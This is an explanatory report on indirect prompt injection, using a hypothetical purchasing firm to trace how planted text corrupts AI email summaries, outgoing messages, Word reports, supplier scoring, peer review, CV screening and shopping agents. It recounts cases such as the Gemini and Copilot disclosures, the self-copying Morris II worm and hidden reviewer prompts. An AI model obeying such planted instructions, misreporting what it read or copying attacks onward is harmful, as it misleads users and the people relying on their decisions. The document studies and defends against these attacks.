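A planted claim may remain in messages and documents that the assistant has since helped people write, even after someone deletes the email it came from. An attacker could corrupt Brackwell's communications in three ways. The assistant might misreport an incoming email, so that a buyer believes a supplier has moved a delivery date when it hasn't. It might add something to an outgoing email that the buyer never meant to send, such as a rival supplier's price. Or it might write a document with planted instructions for the next AI system that reads it. The buyer can catch a misreported email by opening the original, and an altered outgoing email by rereading the draft. Instructions in a finished document may do no harm until a colleague uses the document weeks later.

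### Incoming messages

In July 2025, Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, disclosed that hidden text in an email could make Google's Gemini add a false security alert to its summary of that email. Figueroa explained in TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* that readers saw the alert but not the instruction behind it. Anyone who knew the recipient's address could have sent such an email, and it needed no attachment, so spam filters were less likely to flag it and recipients were less likely to suspect it.

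Google responded that it had updated its models to recognise such attempts and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Particle.news' *Google Deploys Protections for Gmail AI Summaries to Thwart Phishing Exploit* reported that Google had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. A month before the disclosure, Google (2025) had described how Gemini replaces suspicious links in its summaries with a removal notice. Removing links does not protect readers from false statements in a summary.

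Gemini may now warn the user, leave out the suspicious content or decline to respond, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. A missing summary is inconvenient, but it sends the reader back to the original email. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on Google's AI security team, calls indirect prompt injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" and explains that Google measures what each new defence contributes by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without it.

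The security company Permiso tested the same effect in Microsoft's Copilot and found that the result depended on where the user asked for the summary. In the simplest test, Outlook's summarise function detected the suspicious content and did not comply, but it was less predictable when the email was longer and more realistic. Copilot's chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings application, was the most likely to produce a normal-looking summary with the attacker's text added, as TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* also reported. An email that produces a clean summary in one application may therefore still be harmful in another.

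People have spent years learning to distrust suspicious emails, but according to TechRepublic's article on the Copilot tests, this scepticism doesn't carry over to AI summaries. This seems plausible, since the alert reaches readers through a tool their employer provides. However, Permiso's results cover only what Copilot wrote, not how many people would have believed it.

Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in external emails could make Outlook's Copilot shift calendar times in a daily summary or report that the organisation was under cyberattack, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. A false report of a cyberattack would probably prompt an investigation, but someone who missed a meeting because of a changed time might simply blame themselves.

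### Outgoing messages

Måløy also got Outlook's Copilot to insert internal material into replies addressed to the attacker. This breaches confidentiality, but also integrity, because the reply contains something its sender didn't mean to write. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* classifies the flaw as tampering. Yet the severity rating listed in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-55145* (2026) is high for confidentiality and low for integrity, with an overall score of 6.3 out of 10. The low integrity rating may understate the risk for a company whose staff act on what Copilot tells them.

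Sometimes the person who receives the altered message is the one who caused it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, cite a chatbot that tried to sell a $70,000 Chevrolet for $1. The dealership could at least see that this offer was wrong, but an innocent recipient may not notice an altered message. Brodt and colleagues point out that an attacker who hijacks an email assistant can send messages from the victim's own account, in the victim's writing style. If a Brackwell supplier received a changed delivery address this way, the usual advice to check the sender's email address wouldn't help, because it would be genuine. The supplier would have to confirm the change by telephone.

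Microsoft's fix for the Outlook flaw works only if the customer has switched on a setting that marks external senders. A stricter option followed in August 2026. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview feature, off by default, that lets administrators stop Copilot from using external emails as source material. Brackwell would have trouble using it because the purchasing assistant is partly there to compare quotations that arrive by email. A department that mostly emails colleagues within the company would lose much less by turning it on.

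### Documents that carry instructions onward

On 28 July 2026, Måløy published *Context Collapse, Part 3* on his blog, En Klype Salt. He had found that if a user gave Copilot a Word document with hidden instructions as source material, Copilot could alter the report it was drafting and copy the instructions into it. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the report's financial figures. If someone later used that report as a source for another, Copilot could alter the new report and copy the instructions again, even if the original document was gone.

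The attacker needed a way to get the document to the victim, but no access to the victim's Microsoft account. Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The user didn't always have to choose the document, because Copilot could find it while searching their OneDrive, where Microsoft 365 users keep files. The instructions could not spread on their own, however. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, each further step required a user to draft or edit something with Copilot while an affected file was in its context. The attack would therefore spread only as quickly as people reused affected files with Copilot, and fastest in workplaces that build each month's report from the last one.

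Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March, and the company confirmed it on 31 March. In early April, Microsoft introduced a new editing mode in which his original wording no longer worked. He reproduced the attack with different wording on the day he verified the fix. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a day later his attack worked again with the newer GPT-5.6. He and Microsoft had twice extended the usual 90-day wait before publication, to 144 days. When he published, there was still no robust fix for this class of attack, and he withheld the wording he had used.

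According to Måløy, a model has to read a document before it can judge whether the document is safe, and by then the text has already influenced the output. That would explain why the model upgrade failed. Simpler measures outside the model might still work, such as a program that removes invisible text before Copilot reads the file, though this wouldn't stop visible instructions.

Microsoft told customers to treat unfamiliar content with caution and to review what Copilot produces. It also said that its defences block malicious instructions at multiple points. Måløy gives similar advice but warns that customers cannot fully solve the problem themselves. Users won't see hidden text when they look over a source document, and reviewing the finished report helps only if they check its figures against the original accounts. A colleague from another department might miss a halved total that an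 accountant might spot immediately.

### How a claim loses its origin

A false statement can follow a similar route through a company without any hidden text. Suppose a hinge maker called Corley emails Brackwell a quotation and falsely says that its competitor Dunmore has lost its safety certificate. Brackwell's assistant has to reject any supplier without a current certificate, so it would reject Dunmore if it relied on the claim.

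| Where the claim appears | What it has become | Who seems to vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Corley's email | "We hear that Dunmore has lost its safety certificate." | A competitor |
| Step 1: the assistant's summary of the inbox | "Dunmore has reportedly lost its safety certificate." | The assistant |
| Step 2: a buyer's memo to colleagues | "Dunmore has no valid certificate, so please hold new orders." | A Brackwell buyer |
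| Step 3: an answer to another buyer, months later, based on the stored memo | "According to company records, Dunmore is not certified." | Brackwell's purchasing department |
| Step 4: an email that the assistant drafts to Dunmore | "We cannot consider your bid because you are not certified." | Brackwell |

Only Corley acted in bad faith. The assistant left out the name of the person making the claim, as summaries often do. The buyer had dozens of emails to get through, so she trusted the summary and put her name on it. The document store correctly recorded her as the memo's author. Dunmore's real certificate was still in the store, but the memo was newer and seemed to explain why the certificate no longer counted.

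By the third step, a rule that gives internal documents more weight than suppliers' claims would make matters worse, because it would treat a competitor's rumour as company knowledge. A check for agreement between sources might count the email and the memo as two sources. Deleting Corley's email would leave the later versions of the claim in place, just as deleting an email can leave an entry in an assistant's memory. At the fourth step, the claim finally reaches someone who knows it is false, but Brackwell would have lost that chance to correct it if it had stopped inviting bids from Dunmore.

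A person who hears an office rumour can ask a colleague where she heard it, but an assistant that reads only the memo can't recover the sender's name unless the software attached a label of origin that survived each rewriting. Better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't help here, because Corley's claim can spread through ordinary summarising and filing. The Word attack, by contrast, could continue only if Copilot followed a planted instruction at every step.

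### Prompts that copy themselves

Researchers recognised early on that instructions could make a model forward them to others. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave an assistant a mock email that made it send the same message to everyone in a simulated contact list. They compared such prompts to computer worms, which spread by copying themselves between machines.

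In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested the idea more thoroughly with Morris II, named after the worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. They built email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting new emails, and gave them 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results. An assistant that retrieved a poisoned message could copy its instructions into a new email and add sensitive details from the victim's context. The new email could then do the same to the recipient's assistant.

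In one configuration, about one in five emails that an affected assistant wrote compromised a new assistant. The researchers also followed the prompt through a chain of 20 transfers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it copied itself and did its harm nearly 100% of the time, while with Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell to 64%. Newer models have replaced both, so we can't infer from these rates how current assistants would respond. The experiment took place in a controlled setting. *Compositional Threat Analysis* stresses that it showed such a worm was feasible, not that one had spread through public email. *AgentWorm* (2026) later demonstrated self-copying attacks between instances of OpenClaw.

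Morris II's basic idea is more relevant to companies like Brackwell when it is applied to Word documents. An email assistant has to retrieve an old message before it can copy anything from it, but people deliberately give Copilot their earlier reports as source material.

### Counting multi-stage attacks

In January 2026, Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, one of the researchers behind Morris II, argued that the term "prompt injection" had become too narrow. They proposed treating many of these attacks as a kind of malware, which they call promptware. It can have seven stages, in which an attacker gets a prompt into the context, overcomes the model's restrictions, has the model look for useful data or tools, makes the prompt persist, controls it remotely, spreads it and does harm. Attacks can skip stages, and none of the attacks they examined completed all seven.

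Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report five cases with persistence for 2024 in one place and six in another, and their detailed table supports five.

| Period | Cases | Planted text persisted | Attack spread | Four or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 or 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 | 8 | 15 |

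The figures show that researchers have demonstrated longer attacks as assistants have gained memory, tools and access to other applications. They are weaker evidence of a trend in crime. The 2023 group has only three cases, and the share of attacks that spread rose from 25% to 38% between the two later periods. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, and a new kind of multi-stage attack is more likely to become prominent than another simple one.

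Their definitions of persistence and spread are also broad. In half of the 12 recent cases of persistence, the planted text stayed in an email, a document or a similar place until the software retrieved it again. Spread, which they call lateral movement, includes an attack that moves between applications on a single device. Their table lists only two of the eight recent cases of spread as attacks that copied themselves onward, one through code repositories and one in ChatGPT. The Word disclosure came too late for them to include.

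Brodt and colleagues found that defences against spread had received much less attention than defences against the initial injection. The Morris II researchers developed a defence against spread that compares a model's output with its input for signs that a prompt has copied itself. It can act only after a prompt has reached an assistant. It also couldn't single out Corley's claim about Dunmore, because every faithful summary resembles its source.

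### Demonstrations and confirmed losses

Most of the cases in the *Promptware Kill Chain* collection are researchers' demonstrations, as are the Gemini, Outlook and Word disclosures. Many of the demonstrations succeeded against products in everyday use, so the flaws were real. But a researcher who chooses the documents, the request and the moment to test can arguably make almost any chain of events work once. The demonstrations also don't show whether criminals have found the flaws worth exploiting.

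The public record contains few confirmed losses. None of the 36 cases involves a company losing money because an AI system altered a business message or payment details. The losses that Brodt and colleagues name were in cryptocurrency. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. But Freysa was a public game in which people were supposed to try to trick the agent, so it is weak evidence about theft from businesses. Brodt and colleagues also cite the trading bot aixbt, which lost about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. The headline of one report they reference attributes that loss to unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard. If that is correct, the attacker used privileged write access rather than fooling the model with a stranger's message.

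STAR Labs lists the Outlook flaw as not exploited, and Google said much the same about the Gemini flaw. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, so if attackers were altering messages on a large scale, some victims would probably have noticed. Such attacks may become more common, since Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents (*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

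Such losses would also be easy to misclassify, because criminals already send companies false bank details without AI. If Brackwell paid the wrong account because the assistant had misreported an invoice, its accountants might blame ordinary email fraud or a clerk's mistake and never check what the assistant had read.

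## Corrupted decisions in purchasing, hiring and peer review

A single altered document can also send Brackwell's order to the wrong supplier, even if the assistant accurately reports everything it reads.

### One altered document

Suppose the scoring step marks each supplier out of 10 for price, reliability and delivery. The ordering program multiplies the marks by weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and adds them up, and the highest total wins the order. (Multiplying the totals by ten gives the scores out of 100 that Brackwell's buyers see.)

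| Supplier | Price (0.4) | Reliability (0.4) | Delivery (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7.8 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7.4 |
| B, after someone alters one document | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.2 |

B's reliability mark depends on a record of its faulty consignments. Someone removes a few entries, and the model gives B an 8 instead of a 6, which adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to B's total, so the order goes to B. Every step after the alteration is correct. The model gives a fair mark for the record it reads, the program calculates the total correctly, and the order has the right quantity and address. An auditor who repeated the calculation would also get 8.2.

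The alteration worked because the two suppliers' totals were close. To make B win by raising one of its marks, an attacker has to raise that mark by more than the gap between the totals divided by the mark's weight. For reliability this is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or one point. For delivery it is two points, which B can't gain because it already has 9 out of 10. If A had scored 9 on price, its total would have been 8.6 and the altered record would not have changed the outcome. The attacker could also lower A's marks, since A loses if its reliability mark drops below 8.

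A wide gap in marks does not protect against a false claim that triggers a fixed rule. Corley's false claim about Dunmore's safety certificate, for example, could eliminate Dunmore no matter how high its marks were.

### Where a correct model can produce a wrong decision

An attacker could corrupt this decision at four points: the facts extracted from the documents, the question put to the model, the score the model returns, and the report of that score to the program that acts on it. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies three of these and deliberately excludes the score. It uses Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice, a score or a yes-or-no probability instead of free text. In its design, one component extracts facts from a record, another writes the question for Jev, and a third interprets Jev's answer for the code that makes the final decision.

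In each test, the researchers replaced the output of one component and protected everything else, including the original record and Jev itself. They counted an attack as successful only if the final decision was wrong and Jev had correctly answered the question it received.

First, they made a credential's expiry date up to five days later in the extracted facts, so that an expired credential looked valid. Then they reversed a question so that it asked whether permission should be withheld. The final code still treated "yes" as approval, so a correct "yes" approved someone who should have been refused. Finally, they took a genuine answer from before a record changed and presented it as the answer for the current record. Brackwell would make the same mistake if its software reported last year's score for a supplier that had since recalled its hinges.

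| What the researchers changed | Wrong decisions | A check that missed it | A check that caught every case | Legitimate inputs the successful check accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extracted date | 6 of 6 | Using a fixed question, without comparing the facts to the record | Comparing the facts to the record | 33 of 36 |
| The question | 11 of 12 | Asking a model whether the question matched the policy | Confirming that "yes" meant approval | 12 of 12 |
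| The reported answer | 12 of 12 | Confirming that the answer really came from Jev | Matching the answer to the current request | 12 of 12 |

Jev answered incorrectly in the twelfth question test, so Dong and colleagues didn't count it. They then repeated all three attacks on 36 further cases with different rules, and every attack produced a wrong decision. These results don't measure how often such failures occur in practice, because the researchers wrote the cases so that a small change would reverse the decision and assumed that an attacker already controlled one component. But the tests do show that a company can't vouch for a decision by testing the model alone.

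The successful checks also depend on someone keeping the necessary information. An automated auditor accepted all 12 wrong decisions when it saw only the reused question and answer, because neither showed that the record had changed. It accepted none when it saw the full history. Even comparing the extracted facts to the original record wouldn't have protected Brackwell if someone had edited supplier B's record itself, because the facts would have matched it.

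### Hidden text in scientific papers

Peer review provides the most direct evidence on the remaining point, the score a model returns. Journals and conferences ask researchers to judge each other's papers, and some reviewers now give those papers to a chatbot. A paper's author, who wants a high score, therefore has ordinary write access to the model that helps set it.

In July 2025, people discovered hidden instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, papers posted online before formal publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) catalogues 18 of them. Ten were requests for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three outlined what the review should contain. According to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*, a scientist at the chip maker Nvidia had suggested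 the idea in a social media post in November 2024.

Eighteen is probably an undercount, because it depends on authors having been careless. Computer scientist Nil Mamano explains in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that the preprint site arXiv publishes papers' source files, where anyone can read hidden text. Conferences receive only the finished PDF, so an author who kept the instruction in the submission but removed it before posting the preprint would not appear in the catalogue.

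Such hidden prompts have since appeared in published journal papers, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes a paper in a biomechanics journal that Taylor & Francis retracted after its authors confirmed that they had inserted the instructions. The acceptance of a paper with a hidden prompt doesn't prove that the prompt helped, since the reviewers may not have used AI or may have liked the paper anyway.

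### How far hidden text moves a score

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, collected 1,000 AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Simple hidden instructions raised the share recommending acceptance to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any hidden text, which leaves attackers little to gain and makes the reviews unreliable for editors.

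The largest of these experiments, in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 models on 898 conference papers, with and without a concealed instruction that human readers would see as ordinary text. The study treated a score of 8 out of 10 or more as good enough for acceptance. Of the papers that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had originally scored below 8, between 63% and 69% rose to 8 or more with the instruction, depending on the conference. The figure was below 5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and below 8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

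How easily a model was influenced depended more on its maker than on its age. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was about as easy to influence as a Gemini model from the previous year. For some models, the effect also depended heavily on the choice of papers. With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction lifted 94% of low-scoring papers at one conference and only 26% at another.

These percentages are easy to misread because each model had a different set of low-scoring papers. Without hidden text, Gemini 3 Flash gave 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers a score of at least 8, although the organisers had rejected about a quarter of the sample. The instruction therefore changed the outcome for only about 8% of all the ICLR papers. At NeurIPS 2022, where Gemini gave lower scores, it changed the outcome for about 29%. As with Brackwell's suppliers, the damage depends on how many decisions are close enough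 to change, as well as on how readily the model follows the instruction.

Averages can hide large effects on particular AI reviewers or papers. *SafeReview* (2026) found that hidden prompts raised the average rating across several AI reviewers from 5.72 to 7.33, but the rise was 4.26 points for one Gemini model and 0.31 for a model built for reviewing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested 50 papers, mostly ones that ICLR had rejected. Its own reviewing system had the smallest average change in ratings, but the changes varied so widely that some papers' ratings must have changed a lot, and an author needs to change the rating of only one paper.

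*Beyond Imitation* also suggests that another system held up fairly well because its final verdict comes from a second model that doesn't receive the paper's hidden instruction. This is a sensible precaution against commands, but inflated praise in the reviews the second model reads can still affect its verdict.

Authors can improve an AI review without using a hidden command. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, improved the AI review about 38% of the time, and more than 50% of the time when the AI had first suggested rejection. On a 10-point scale, the strongest version added 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. In Li and colleagues' tests, a hidden command had not raised any paper's score to 8 with GPT-5.4 Mini, so the model's resistance to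 commands evidently didn't protect it against flattering prose.

It's hard to call the rewording an attack, because authors are entitled to edit their abstracts, they hide nothing, and the content stays the same. But the AI also gave reworded papers higher marks for soundness, which rewording can't improve. This is a flaw in the scoring, and a conference wouldn't fix it by banning hidden text.

### Conference rules, and how much AI reviews count

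ICML, another large machine-learning conference, declared in July 2025 that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct. Its reviewers were not supposed to use AI, but ICML's *Publication Ethics* still compares such an author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight bodies but let the papers stand, because the event was about a week away.

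The 2026 rules are stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions for it, even if some co-authors did not know. That last provision harms innocent people. The author whom Mamano interviewed had added a prompt without consulting the co-authors, and the conference rejected their paper too.

All of this matters only if AI reviews affect decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers were banned from using AI, while others could use it for limited help. Which policy applied had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. However, in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI anyway, and 36.5% of the others admitted a use that their policy disallowed,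 so the two groups' actual use of AI may have differed less than their rules did. The experiment also compared policies across all papers, most of which presumably contained no attempt to manipulate a model, so it doesn't show how AI use affects decisions on the few that do.

### When the organisers hide the text

To enforce the ban, the organisers of ICML 2026 picked two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI system to include both in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML removed the reviews. Many of the reviewers had also submitted papers of their own, and ICML rejected 497 of these for the violations, about 2% of all submissions.

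A person checked each flagged review, and the organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging any review at 0.0001. They also estimated that most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. NeurIPS, a third major conference, adopted a similar approach later in 2026.

This can reasonably be called prompt injection. The chatbot's user is the reviewer, who didn't ask for two random phrases, and the organisers hid the instruction from the reviewer. ICML's own rules for authors define prompt injection as inserting crafted text into a paper to manipulate language models, which fairly describes what the organisers did. They also placed the text in every paper, including those read by reviewers who were allowed to use AI for help. ICML took no action against those reviewers, but the instruction could still have affected their chatbots' output.

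The method has also harmed bystanders. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for NeurIPS, told The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the objection only after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help an author whose reviewer never asks. Auer also argued that a trap erodes trust by treating reviewers as suspects.

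The organisers, by contrast, run the review process and are responsible for the papers they send out. The ICML reviewers they punished had explicitly agreed to the ban. The phrases contained no instruction to raise or lower the score, so they did not affect the verdict. ICML judges hidden prompts by their purpose and accepts those meant to detect AI use. Nihar Shah, who led the effort, said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

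Some authors have tried the same defence. The author Mamano interviewed compared a hidden request for praise to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since nothing happens unless someone breaks the rules. But unlike the hot sauce, the prompt rewards the person who planted it, at the expense of everyone who submitted an honest paper, and it does so precisely when the safeguard has failed. The author later conceded that a prompt with no benefit to the paper would have been better, although a reviewer who spotted an obviously odd result could work around it.

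If prompt injection is defined by authority, the organisers' text qualifies, because their authority over reviewers doesn't extend to the reviewers' chatbots. But it isn't an attack on the decision, since it doesn't try to change which papers are accepted. It is similar to a company sending its own staff fake phishing emails to test them. The organisers should still protect authors from blame for text the organisers inserted.

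### Agents that shop for people

The peer review experiments didn't measure whether an inflated score changed a person's final choice. Wang and colleagues, whose *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* distinguished permission to publish from authority over someone's agent, followed the influence one step further. They gave an assistant based on GPT-5 a choice of three products or services and access to the user's needs and preferences. The seller of one option could write only the text attached to its own listing, and couldn't see anything about the user or change the published facts about any option.

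The experiment covered 144 cases in each of three simulated settings, with six models playing the user. When the seller's text contained instructions to the agent, the share of users who approved the seller's option rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in the first setting, from 15.9% to 62.8% in the second and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third.

Much of the effect came from the agent's knowledge of the user. In the first setting, where GPT-5 also played the user, 43.8% of users approved the option when the instructions only promoted it. Approval rose to 79.9% when the instructions also told the agent to connect the option to the user's needs, which the seller never learned. The agent chose the product first, then gave the user a true, personal reason to buy it.

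All the options met the user's basic requirements, but the seller's option was still less successful when its published quality and cost were worse than its rivals'. In a separate test, the simulated users rejected every proposal whose configuration didn't match what they needed, however long the pitch was. A seller in this position can therefore win a close contest more easily than it can sell somebody the wrong thing, which is consistent with the arithmetic for suppliers A and B.

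Because all the users were models, the percentages don't predict how people would behave. Real shoppers might compare prices elsewhere or distrust an unfamiliar brand. They might also be less attentive than a model that has been asked to weigh a proposal carefully. Brackwell's ordering program is more vulnerable than either the shoppers or the models, because it has no preferences that could lead it to reject the assistant's recommendation.

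### Job applications and advertisements

With a CV, as with a scientific paper, the person being judged writes most of what the model reads. Mamano notes that applicants already hide prompts in CVs to get past AI screening. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected planted instructions from the public web, including some aimed at hiring systems. People had posted some of the instructions on other companies' platforms, for example in job advertisements, so both employers' and job-hunters' systems may encounter them.

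The peer-review results are only a rough guide to hiring. A CV is much shorter than a paper, and a recruiter may ask a model to compare applicants instead of scoring each one alone. How the text is prepared could also matter. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing planted instructions, compliance reached 8% on plain text but no more than 1.1% when the software preserved the page's structure. A screening system that converts CVs to plain text may therefore remove cues that would help the model ignore planted instructions.

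Some hiring errors are also hard to discover. Suppose 200 people apply for a job at Brackwell, and a model picks ten for interview. If hidden text lifts a weak applicant into the top ten, the interviewers may well notice that this person can't do the job, but they won't learn about the stronger applicant who was pushed down to eleventh, because nobody reads that CV. A company that judged its screening system by the quality of the people it interviewed would miss the good applicants it wrongly rejected.

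In advertising review, a platform decides whether an advert may run, so an attacker needs only one approval. Unit 42, which examined money-radar, also reported in 2026 finding a web page with instructions meant to make an AI reviewer approve an advert. The page is evidence that someone tried to deceive a reviewer, but not that a platform ran the advert. However, an advertiser who fails can often submit again, and a wrong approval harms consumers.

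### Whether human review catches the error

Many companies would respond to these examples by having a person approve the result. The ICML case shows that this safeguard can fail. Each of the 795 flagged reviews contained phrases that came from a hidden instruction, and the machine learning expert responsible for the review submitted it without removing them.

The number doesn't measure how often people miss planted text, because nobody knows how many reviewers noticed the phrases and deleted them. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless users. Reviewers might also have paid more attention to the score than to an odd phrase, because a wrong verdict matters more. But planted praise would be harder to spot than a random phrase, since praise is normal in a review.

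Sometimes the person can't see the problem. Techdirt quotes Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warning that an AI tool reads all the text in a legal brief, including white text on a white background, while the judge reads only what is visible. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had been caught hiding prompts in court filings and responded by hiding more. People can catch hidden text, but not reliably by rereading the visible page.

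People who read AI summaries may also be influenced without realising it. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 278 people that used Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews. The summaries changed what participants thought of the products, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the original reviews and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. In another experiment, described in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a positive AI summary, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews.

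People who have read a document may still be misled by an AI's account of it. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read an AI summary of an article or discussed the article with a chatbot. Some summaries and conversations were accurate, and others included false details. When participants were then asked which points the article had contained, small errors in a conversation could lead them to remember things that weren't there. A buyer who read a quotation last week and checks it today against the assistant's account might also misremember what it said.

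In these experiments, the models introduced the distortions in the shopping summaries and the researchers designed the misleading conversations, so no outside attacker was involved. The results show how people respond to wrong or slanted output, whatever its cause, but not how often an attacker could produce it. None of the participants was a professional approving a purchase with company money.

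Human review works better when its design accounts for these weaknesses. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool for reviewing scientific literature, cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when the software made them stop and think, for instance by having them give their own answer first. People also liked that software less, which may explain why companies prefer a simple "approve" button.

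At Brackwell, a buyer could use the original records to mark suppliers for reliability before seeing the assistant's marks. This would expose a mark the assistant had inflated or a date the software had extracted wrongly. It wouldn't expose the altered record of faulty consignments, because the buyer would read the same record and might also give supplier B an 8. To detect that alteration, the buyer would need a second source, such as the warehouse's own list of returned goods.

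Brackwell can't check every mark this way, so it might send only close decisions to a buyer. The original contest between A and B, with a gap of 0.4, would qualify. But an attacker who raised B's reliability to 10 would give B a total of 9.0 and a lead of 1.2, which might look too clear to need review. It would be safer to find the single mark that the result depends on and check the evidence for it. In the altered contest, this is B's reliability, since B would lose if that mark fell back to 6.

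## How often attacks occur and succeed, and what training and filters change

How much checking Brackwell should pay for depends on how often attacks happen, how often they work and what they cost. Researchers have counted planted instructions on the web, and many have measured how often models follow such instructions in tests. Companies would most like to know how often following them leads to real harm, but there seems to be no public estimate of that.

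To estimate its losses, Brackwell would have to multiply these quantities. Suppose its assistant reads 50 emails with planted instructions a year and obeys 2% of them, and half of the obeyed instructions lead to a wrong order or payment. Brackwell should then expect 50 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5 harmful incidents a year, or one every two years. A better model that obeyed only 0.2% would cut this to one every twenty years, but if attackers also sent ten times as many emails, the rate would still be one every two years.

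### Planted instructions on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues made one of the first large counts of prompt injections online. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches, because the same phrases can appear in news stories or tutorials about the attack. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

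In Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained a confirmed injected instruction. An agent's chance of encountering one depends on which sites it visits, because the instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, and relatively common on some sites for jobs, shopping and web hosting.

Site operators had placed most of the instructions themselves. Of all those collected, 78% were part of a site's own content, 20% were in material that other people had posted, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in users' comments.

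Many operators seemed to want AI systems to leave them alone. About 4,100 instructions were meant to stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, much as ICML's hidden phrases exposed AI reviews. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to spoil a model's output, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. Around 1,500 promoted something, such as a product or a favourable review, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Some instructions fell into more than one group. The total of 15,387 is therefore a poor measure of the threat to a company like Brackwell, which has most to fear from the roughly 1,500 promotional ones.

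Many of the instructions were also copied. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases. One template appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an instruction then. A simple filter could catch much of this material.

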